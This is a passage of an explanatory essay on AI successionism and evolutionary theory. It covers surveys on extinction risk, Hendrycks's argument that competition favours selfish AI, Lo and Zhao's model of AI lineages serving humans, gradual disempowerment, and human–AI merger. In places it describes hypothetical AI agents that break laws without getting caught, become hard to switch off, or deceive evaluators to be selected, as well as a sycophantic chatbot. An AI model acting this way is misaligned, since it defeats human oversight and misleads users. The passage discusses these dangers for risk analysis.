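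### Kulveit's explanation of why the belief spreads

Kulveit, who had described gradual disempowerment earlier in 2025, asked why anyone would come to favour replacement. He answered that the belief relieves discomfort. For example, a woman who works at an AI company may know the argument that very powerful machines could destroy humanity, yet she helps make machines more powerful and thinks of herself as a good person. She may also feel sad imagining machines outdoing everything she is proud of, and dislike being on the losing side of history.

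She can reduce the tension by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for careful people to build the machines than careless ones. Or she can decide that the machines are humanity's rightful heirs, which lets her see herself as a hero, their rise as the course of history, and the future as good. Kulveit compares the spread of such ideas to evolution. People recombine old material, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and Moravec's description of machines as our children, and they pass on the combinations that bring the most relief. He adds that chatbots can now also spread these ideas, since some of them win users' sympathy by claiming to be conscious.

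Kulveit offers no measurements, and a similar story could be told about almost anyone. One reader replied that a similar essay could explain belief in the dangers of AI, and that it is bad manners to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit admitted having overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom. He also made a testable prediction. People closest to the development of advanced AI should feel the most discomfort, so they should be more likely than other computer scientists to accept replacement, and increasingly so as the machines improve.

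Even if the prediction came true, it would not show that the belief is false. A patient may be convinced that a lump is harmless because she can't bear to think otherwise, and still be right. Kulveit does think successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives separate reasons for this in an appendix, such as that most people want their children to inherit the future and that replacement could destroy valuable things nobody yet understands. The psychological explanation can weaken the argument that a belief is probably true because many people hold it. If a belief would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them hold it is little evidence in its favour.

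### What surveys of the public and of researchers asked

The closest evidence of what the public thinks about machine successors comes from opinion surveys about extinction and superintelligence. The polling company YouGov and the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, each surveyed American adults in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, did the same in 2025. The largest survey of experts, by AI Impacts, drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted.

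| Survey | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Sentience Institute | US adults, 2023 | Whether to ban AI that is smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
| Sentience Institute | US adults, 2023 | Whether to ban sentient AI | 69% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
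| AI Impacts | AI researchers, late 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, late 2023 | Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, late 2023 | Chance that AI causes the same within a hundred years | Median 5% |

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each researcher received one of the three extinction questions at random, which let AI Impacts check whether small changes in wording mattered. The second question produced a higher figure than the first, though it should have produced a lower one because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. This suggests that many respondents were making rough guesses and that mentioning a particular danger made it seem more likely.

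The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it is unclear from the answers which of the two the researchers had in mind. The percentages don't measure approval either, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance almost certainly hopes it won't happen.

The public surveys also have limits. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. People can also favour a ban because they fear for their jobs, without having thought about extinction. All three surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

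Faggella thinks consciousness would make a successor worthy, but 69% of the Americans surveyed by the Sentience Institute wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, a slightly larger share than wanted to ban AI that was merely smarter than people. Respondents may have worried about the machines' suffering or about having to give them rights, or they may just have found the idea creepy. Whatever their reasons, the trait Faggella values most in a successor does not seem to make the public more willing to have one.

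### The claim that 5–10% of AI developers accept replacement

People who write about successionism sometimes claim that 5–10% of AI developers would accept the replacement of humanity. The figure looks like a survey result and is easy to confuse with the medians of 5% and 10% in the AI Impacts survey, but those medians are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, not the share of developers who would accept being replaced.

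The claim appears to come from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. He wrote online that, as far as he could recall, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that it would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% argued it would be good. Together, the two groups make up roughly 10%.

Critch's testimony deserves some weight because he has had many of these conversations, but he did not choose the people at random, ask them all the same question or publish a count. Even if he had questioned 100 randomly chosen developers and five had accepted extinction, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 11%. His actual sample is less reliable, because people who enjoy defending shocking opinions are more likely to argue about human extinction, and he is more likely to remember them. On the other hand, some developers may hold the view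 and keep quiet about it, as the secrecy at the New York symposium suggests.

A fairly inexpensive survey could settle the matter, but these surveys lacked the necessary questions. AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed about the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes and gave human extinction as an example, so anyone who thought extinction might be good would have had trouble answering. None of the surveys included a question about whether people would accept conscious, happy and decent machine successors if nobody had to die early, which is the case that Shiller defends, or about whether they would feel differently about a merger than about replacement. Sutton wants succession to be voluntary, so he would need people's answers to both questions.

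## What natural selection among AI systems would favour (2023–2026)

Moravec described machines as the next carriers of inheritance, and Sutton calls them the next great stage of the universe. Neither claim depends on natural selection, the narrowest and best understood sense of evolution. Since 2023 several researchers have asked whether AI systems evolve by natural selection, and what kind of machine would spread if they did.

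### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies build them for different jobs with different data. They resemble their predecessors, because developers adjust old models, reuse training data and imitate rivals. They also spread at different rates, because customers abandon poor models and competitors copy good ones. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, requires only that later individuals resemble earlier ones, so nothing like birth is necessary.

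The equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parent and offspring:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of descendants an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the trait differs between the descendants and their parent. Suppose one chatbot flatters users in 20% of its answers and developers base three new chatbots on it, while another flatters in 10% and developers base one on it. The average rate of flattery starts at 15%. If the new chatbots behave like their parents, it rises to 17.5%, which is the effect of selection. If developers also train each new chatbot to flatter 5 percentage points less than its parent, the average falls to 12.5%, because deliberate design outweighs selection, which still favours flattery.

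*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and adapt each other's, and compared the traits that developers had recorded for each model. Models in the same family resembled each other, which is evidence that models inherit traits. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child.

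Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If two bacteria each differ from their parent by one random mutation, they will usually differ from each other by two. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction, as when two developers both train a general model to follow instructions.

AI systems therefore meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, so the term "evolutionary" can literally apply to them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that this reveals much about what AI systems will become. They use a later framework by Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from a small number of parents, and small changes accumulate over many generations. AI developers, however, borrow from any rival, and can replace a whole design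 at once because they have some idea of how the new one will behave. Natural selection explains less about the result as foresight plays a larger part in the process.

### Why competition might favour selfish machines

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to matter a great deal and to favour selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the lioness is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

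Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, and some others, so it will sometimes earn more and other companies will copy it. A company is also more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one that runs its payroll, stock control and much of its email. Bostrom worried in 2004 that competition would remove what people value in minds, and Hendrycks thinks it would also add traits that people fear.

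Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation, but Hendrycks thinks the usual causes of cooperation would not protect people. Animals benefit from returning favours when each has something to offer, but a far more capable machine would gain little from human help. Animals make sacrifices for relatives because they share many genes, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Groups whose members help each other can beat other groups, but a group of machines might do better without slow human members. The argument about favours holds only once people have little left to offer, so until then the machines' dependence on people might give them some protection.

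Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it can cover an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. By this standard wheat is selfish, since it has spread over much of the world's farmland at the expense of other plants. Boudry and Friederich accept that talk of "selfish replicators" extends to domesticated species, but only in this harmless sense. For example, a breed of sheep can spread because it is placid. Selection will, almost by definition, favour AI systems that get themselves copied, but this does not imply that it will favour systems that seize power.

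Hendrycks's argument is a problem for successionists who would welcome machine successors because they evolved. Animals evolved claws, toxins and armour, which take resources to produce and often left a species no better off than its ancestors. Hendrycks expects similar arms races among AI systems if nobody restrains them, and thinks the machines could suffer. The machines that Moravec hoped would explore space might spend their time fighting each other instead.

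### Breeders and their competitors

Developers choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which sheep to breed. People usually prefer docile animals, and Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by developers could likewise favour obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that nothing in the pressures or learning methods that shape AI would produce a desire to dominate. Because people select AI systems for usefulness, the systems become submissive and even sycophantic. On this view, the danger is that they will agree with users' unrealistic beliefs.

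In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but many users missed the old one's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The model stayed in use because people were fond of it, which does not mean it was good for them.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that breeders also compete. Modern meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking. A farmer who preferred sturdier birds would need more feed and time to produce the same meat, and unless customers paid extra, he would lose business to farmers who kept the faster-growing birds. Competition could therefore produce lame chickens even if no farmer wanted them. Similarly, a developer who trains a profitable but harmful trait out of a chatbot may leave it with fewer descendants.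 Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Competition limits what developers can choose, as the reply says, but it doesn't always reward the same things. Competition among chicken farmers has not produced chickens that attack farmers. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies, including aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash and governments ground unsafe planes. However, deception by an AI system may be harder to notice than a plane crash, because the misled user may be very pleased with the system.

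*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, replacing random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs. In this model, reproductive success need not rise over time without further assumptions, so evolution among machines does not guarantee progress even in reproductive success. But if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Suppose a system can raise its evaluation score by five points either by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Evaluators who can't tell the difference will select for both without knowing it.

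Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed. He recommends more careful training objectives, something like a conscience inside AI systems, and regulation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition altogether. He expects each safeguard to have gaps and hopes that several together will have fewer. The safeguards don't require developers to stop competing on speed or price, as long as customers and governments can detect and penalise the harmful traits.

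Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if superintelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Selection would then favour whatever helped the systems survive, and people would be in grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, which evade drugs and vaccines without any intelligence. The three researchers think evolving AI could likewise become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry agrees that the danger is possible but thinks it is further away than they suggest.

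### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every AI system stayed docile. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the economies, states and cultures that would use these systems. It argues that they have served people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they have needed people to do the work. A society that let its workers starve would soon stop functioning. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

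In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed at about 60% for over a century. A barista can buy things because somebody pays her to make coffee. If a machine can do her job, a café that replaces her saves her wages and avoids the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers but not to software. A café that keeps her has to charge more and may lose its customers. Young people who see this coming have less reason to learn a trade, so employers find fewer skilled workers and have another reason to use machines.

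*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder and a harsher result. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off or even get richer, through shares or government payments, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family living comfortably on $40,000 a year when heating and rent cost $15,000 could become destitute if data centres drove that cost up to $45,000, even if films and medical advice were free.

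Governments would have weaker reasons to listen to people whose taxes, work and obedience they no longer needed. Oil states roughly show what can happen when a state depends less on its citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies get much of their revenue from oil, and their citizens are prosperous but can't vote their rulers out. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is one of the most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. Good institutions can evidently survive when a state depends less on its citizens' work, though Norway still relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

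Culture may be the least obvious case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, highlights the point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. The Shakers, an American religious movement, forbade their members to have children and have almost disappeared. If machines could write sermons, run farms and recruit followers, a belief might spread widely even if its believers fared badly.

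The three could also weaken each other. Voters might tax AI companies to protect human incomes, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying and turning public opinion against the tax. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. It was presented at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a category for arguments, and does not measure how far the process has gone.

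The economist Tyler Cowen was not convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control, and pointed out that a lone individual has almost no power against a society united against him. Societies seldom unite like that, and Cowen saw no reason to expect AI systems to. This is a good reply to the worry that machines will conspire against people, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on a conspiracy. The number of horses and mules in America fell from more than 20 million early in the twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and cars were cheaper, not because anyone conspired against the animals. People have advantages that horses lacked, such as votes and property, and the disagreement is about how long those would keep their value.

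*Why do we need social singularity* points out that the gradual scenarios take AI progress for granted. People's losses could also interrupt that progress. Households without wages buy less, so the companies that sell to them have less to spend on AI, and the money for the next data centre may run out. Progress would then stall before people lost everything, unless companies could prosper by selling mainly to each other, the kind of economy *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about.

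### A model of machines that need people

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed them. Lo and Zhao (2026) tested this conjecture with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November 2026. Lo is a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the paper's central idea is a kind of insurance.

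The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited policy, such as those in one family of AI models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts about three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

In each cycle, an instance can put all its resources into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call "self-directed" behaviour. Or it can give up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public-health work, which they call "aligned" behaviour. "Aligned" usually describes an AI system that tries to do what people want, but in the model the label depends only on how a system uses its resources. A system that despised people would count as aligned if it gave up resources to serve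 them.

In each cycle, a shock hits every instance in a lineage at once with probability p. It could be a fault in their shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Lo and Zhao note that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem, and one fault in a shared model could stop all such agents together. After a shock, instances need to be restored. Humans can do this, which gives each instance they help hH descendants. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which gives every instance hA descendants.

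Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only aligned instances, and at s = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind. If m is the number of descendants a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle, the averages are as follows.

| Behaviour | Cycle with a shock | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·hH + hA | m(1 − c) |
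| Self-directed | (1 − s)hH + hA | m |

### Why long-run growth is what counts

Suppose that service uses a tenth of an instance's resources, shocks come in 2% of cycles, m is 1.5 and hH is 1. Suppose also that humans restore only aligned instances and that AI cannot restore itself. A self-directed instance then leaves 1.47 descendants on average, compared with about 1.34 for an aligned one. But a lineage made up entirely of self-directed instances dies out at the first shock, because nobody restores them.

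The averages are misleading because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles nine times and then falls to zero has an average growth factor of 1.8, but it is extinct. Multiplying growth factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so over many cycles the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth comes to outnumber the others. A single fall to zero makes that average minus infinity, however much the lineage grows in other cycles.

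The next table shows the sizes of lineages with different aligned shares over 50 cycles, one of which includes a shock. Each size is relative to that of a self-directed lineage after 49 normal cycles.

| Aligned share | After 49 normal cycles | Fraction that survives the shock | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.611 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.372 | 0.2 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
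| 100% | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |

The lineage that is 20% aligned ends up largest, at about 13 times the size of the fully aligned one. It gives up some growth in every normal cycle but survives when disaster strikes. Lineages that happen to behave this way become more common, even if no machine understands or cares about the trade-off.

### How much service selection favours

For a lineage with aligned share f, the average logarithm of growth is

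p ln[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

where r = 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share that selection favours when humans offer restoration but no other reward:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

The formula applies when s is above 0.5. The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. At exactly 0.5, service brings a loss and no gain, so selection favours providing no service.

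The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and falls when service is burdensome. The term containing 1 − s is the value lost because humans also rescue instances that did nothing for them. The term containing hA/hH reflects the lineage's ability to rescue itself. The normal growth rate m has dropped out, so how fast AI multiplies in good times does not affect the share.

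With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives these results.

| Targeting accuracy s | hA/hH | Calculation | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 − 0 − 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.1225 − 0 | about 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0 − 0.098 | about 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1225 − 0.1225 | 0 |

At these values of p and c, selection favours some service to humans only if targeting is more than about 86% accurate, even when AI depends on humans completely. If AI can do a tenth of its own repairs, 90% accuracy is too low for selection to favour any service. Once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can, even perfect targeting no longer helps.

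For selection to favour the service, the benefit has to return to the lineage that provided it. Keeping humans healthy and able to make repairs is not enough. If one lineage's public-health work saves the engineers who restore every lineage, its competitors gain as much as it does without doing the work.

Rewarding service in normal times works much better than rescue. If B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output, selection favours complete alignment whenever rB is at least c, the fraction of output lost through alignment. If that loss is 10% and targeting is 90% accurate, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

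### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage might use some of its output to repair itself. In the example with perfect targeting, an instance that gives up a tenth of its output to serve humans gets one unit of restoration in return, or ten units of restoration per unit of output. If better technology raised the return on self-repair above ten, selection would favour putting output into self-repair and none into serving people. The change would be abrupt, because the more efficient form of insurance replaces the other completely.

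Population growth can have the same effect if human repair capacity is limited, even if no AI gets better at repairing itself. Suppose AI can restore itself only 1% as well as humans can restore it. If the AI population grows a little more than twentyfold while the total amount of human help stays the same, each instance gets less than a twentieth of the help it had before. The ratio of self-repair to human repair then passes one-fifth, and the aligned share falls to zero.

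Humans might also stop targeting their help. Checking which systems deserve it takes effort, and if everybody enjoys the results, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as an inherited human trait, and find that selection among humans eliminates it when the benefits are shared equally. This part of the model is hard to apply to real societies, because checking doesn't have to depend on an inherited trait. Countries pay food inspectors out of taxes and could pay AI inspectors the same way. Voters might not keep paying for them, but that is a political question.

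The draft also considers restricting copying directly, but this can fail to produce the behaviour humans want when evaluations contain errors. Even if the restrictions worked, their effect would last only if something kept rewarding service to humans after they ended. If service reduced an instance's rate of copying by 5% per AI generation, with 50 AI generations per human generation and no targeting, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

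### When humans survive

The share of service that is best for copying AI may be smaller than the share people need. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γH + Λ[f·β₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γH is how fast humans would multiply without AI, β₊ is the good that aligned activity does them, and β₋ is the harm that self-directed activity does. Λ measures how much AI affects people, and it rises towards a limit, Λ∞, as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. At that limit, human numbers hold steady only if the aligned share is at least

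(β₋ − γH/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋)

If a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and natural human growth is tiny beside both effects, the required share of aligned activity is a half. In the worked example, even perfect targeting and complete dependence produced a share of only 0.20. For that to be enough, the good per unit would have to be about four times the harm.

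The outcome depends on whether AI could outgrow humanity without human help. If it could, and the aligned share stays above the required level, both populations grow without limit. If the share stays below that level, the human population shrinks towards zero while AI keeps multiplying.

Humans have some protection if AI cannot restore itself at all and people's ability to restore it shrinks with their numbers. As people die out, repairs become scarcer, shocks destroy more of the AI population, and the AI does less harm. In this case, human numbers cannot dwindle to zero, even when too little of the AI's activity serves them, but the human population could still lose most of its members repeatedly. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans decline, the AI population collapses, humans recover, and then AI begins to grow again.

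Luck can decide the outcome when AI can restore itself but human help still matters. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation in which a larger human population could restore more AI, which raised the aligned share. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for humans to multiply, and the share rose above the required 0.32. Another run with the same starting point had only one early shock, and AI grew too quickly and humans declined towards zero. Humans prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

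### What this does to Butler's conjecture

Dependence can favour kindness in the model, as Butler supposed, but only if people help the machines that serve them and withhold help from the others. Hens can't withhold eggs from farmers who cage them. Shoppers who pay extra for free-range eggs reward better treatment, and have influenced it more than the hens have.

Humans may not target their help in the way the model requires. When a data centre fails, the company that owns the models restarts them because they make money, whether or not they have benefited humanity. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because its customers liked it. The value of s may be high if popularity and profit closely follow human benefit, but otherwise it may be little better than chance. Lo and Zhao do not estimate s from data.

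They chose their other parameters for illustration too, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. Their equation for human growth is a reduced form, so they assume an overall effect of AI on human numbers without explaining how wages, food prices or decisions about having children would produce it. They also assume from the start that self-directed machines do harm. A reader who thinks most machines would leave people alone should expect a lower required share.

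The insurance also works only if instances in the same lineage act independently. If they all did the same thing in each cycle because they shared the same software and instructions, a mixed strategy would offer no advantage, and selection would favour serving humans either always or never. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1, perfect targeting and hA/hH = 0.1, independent instances would settle at an aligned share of about 10%, but instances that acted together would settle at zero.

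The equations also include the number of people but not how much power they have. Twenty billion humans could live comfortably while machines made every important decision, and this would count as coexistence in the model.

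## Whether humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary unit (2023–2026)

Lo and Zhao treat humans and machines as separate populations that affect each other. Kurzweil expects them to merge, so that nobody who joins is taken over. Evolutionary biologists have a test for whether two living things have become one, and since 2023 a few have applied it to humans and AI.

### How two microbes became one individual

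Animals, plants and fungi all descend from a partnership that two microbes formed about two billion years ago. A bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The result was the eukaryotic cell. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

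The two microbes became one individual only once they reproduced together. From then on, whatever helped the pair leave descendants helped both of them, so selection acted on the pair. A mitochondrion, for example, reaches the next generation only inside a new cell. A clownfish and a sea anemone also live together and protect each other, but they breed separately, so the fish can have many offspring in a year when the anemone has few.

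This was a major evolutionary transition, a change in which separate units become parts of a new individual that selection acts on. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995 with a list of eight transitions. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), they defined these mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information, and critics objected that the list lacked unity. Biologists now ask whether a new population of evolutionary individuals has appeared. The printing press changed how information is stored, but it doesn't meet this criterion because readers and books don't reproduce together as a unit.

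Joint reproduction also restrains a unit's parts. Koonin proposes in *The first major transition* (2026) that genetic molecules may have begun as parasites inside primitive cells that had no genes. In his model, cells carrying these molecules could take over only if the molecules' copying was tied to the cell's division. This link partly suppressed selection for the molecules that copied fastest.

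### Partnerships that start with outside help

Selection can't act on pairs until pairs reproduce, so it is hard to see how it could have produced their joint reproduction in the first place. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can do the job at first, which he calls "ecological scaffolding". He describes an experiment that two colleagues performed with bacteria:

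1. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria of the same strain, so that each mixture glowed yellow.
2. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the mixtures and used samples of about 100 cells from the others to start two new mixtures each.
3. In one version they chose the survivors at random. In the other they kept the yellowest.

After 35 rounds of random selection, every mixture had turned green because the green bacteria grew faster. When the researchers selected for colour, yellow mixtures persisted. The bacteria had not merged, since the researchers were still keeping them together. But in computer models, such partners can evolve interactions that preserve the balance after the outside help stops.

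Rainey thinks a law could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. It would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to have the contents of theirs copied to a device for each child. Nobody would need to put AI into an egg or a sperm. He expects inheritance from one parent to work best, as it does with mitochondria, because inheritance from both could cause conflict between the two versions. He worries that governments or religious groups would slant the contents to serve their own goals.

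He called such transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but the evolution would take longer. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. For much of that time, people could repeal the law or stop using their devices.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg published an opinion piece in PNAS, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, about a merger that might come about through growing dependence. According to its opening, reproduced in a blog post of the same title (Bownds, 2025), AI already shapes what people see, choose, believe and do, through systems ranging from personal recommendations to large-scale decision-making. A press release from Rainey's institute, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary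 Biology, 2025), gives the early signs as social influence, feedback loops and people's growing dependence on AI.

People's behaviour changes AI systems, and the systems change how people think and act. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes the biologists Rainey and Hochberg, who write that AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". Humans could then be subcomponents of something that AI coordinates. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that Rainey and Hochberg describe their thesis as speculative.

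Their examples are good evidence of dependence but weak evidence of merger. A man with no sense of direction may be helpless without his navigation app, but his children aren't born with it, so having children doesn't spread the app. For humans and AI to become a single unit of selection, human–AI pairs would have to produce new pairs that resembled them, and some kinds of pair would have to produce more than others.

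Bownds takes the piece to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of a culture and its AI. Rainey's 2023 paper gives a reason for doubt. One society can expand and replace another, but it does not produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives.

If a merger did happen, people could lose a great deal of independence. Genes joined in a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after the animal dies. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands, and mitochondria can't live outside the cell as their ancestors did.

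### When a lineage makes its own partner

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion began as a separate organism, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new part from within. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition because the new part would look like just a tool.

Products of a lineage usually stay part of it or remain tools. A duplicated gene, for example, can change how a cell works without becoming a separate individual. But something an organism produces can also escape and become a rival. A tumour that spreads among Tasmanian devils descends from one animal's cells and now evolves as a separate lineage. In some experiments with microbes, mutant cells that had exploited a group instead became the means by which groups reproduced. None of these cases involves a manufactured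 object, so they show only that new parts or rivals can come from within a lineage.

Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved in human evolution:

1. AI systems become lasting infrastructure. They improve through retraining but don't reproduce, and they affect which people do well.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, and humans and AI come to depend on each other, much as the two microbes did.
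3. Children reliably receive AI systems from their parents, so that AI becomes part of human inheritance.

AI as infrastructure only alters selection, because no human–AI pair reproduces. Separate AI lineages and inherited AI could both create composite lineages, in which human–AI pairs descend from earlier pairs. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

He classes today's language models as infrastructure. This is slightly too simple, because developers adapt one another's models, creating family trees. But even a model with thousands of descendants has not merged with its users, because its descendants don't depend on the users' descendants.

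A more basic objection is that selection may not need reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. If so, lasting infrastructure could be part of an evolutionary unit even though it leaves no offspring. Researchers would still have to show that people and the infrastructure succeed or fail together, even though a data centre can keep running after thousands of its users have died.

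Rainey's most plausible example may be a business. Businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If an AI system contained a company's routines, training and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a very similar company. This could take weeks rather than a human generation. Companies would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also focuses on organisations that replicate, because he finds it unclear how humans and separate AI lineages would come under this kind of selection. The new individual would be the company, with each person a replaceable part of it, though employees can resign and their children don't belong to the firm.

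### An assistant handed down from mother to daughter

Suppose a girl grows up with an AI assistant that starts as a copy of her mother's. It knows which illnesses run in the family and how her grandmother handled money. It helps her choose a school, a job and perhaps a husband, and when she has a daughter, she copies it for the child. The possible evolutionary unit here is the pair of one woman and her assistant.

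| Condition | What would meet it | Assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs vary in ways that affect how many new pairs they produce | Some assistants' advice leads to larger families | Partly met: memories and settings differ, but millions of people use the same model |
| New pairs resemble their parents | A daughter's assistant behaves more like her mother's than like a stranger's | Mostly fails: companies replace the model many times before a child grows up |
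| Pairs reproduce as pairs | A child's birth leads to a new copy of the family's assistant | Fails: people open accounts, and assistants spread without any births |

The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose half of all mothers have assistants that encourage them to see friends, and these women average 2.2 children. The other half have assistants that keep them entertained alone, and average 1.8. If every daughter inherits her mother's kind of assistant, the ratio of sociable to solitary assistants after ten generations is

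(2.2/1.8)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

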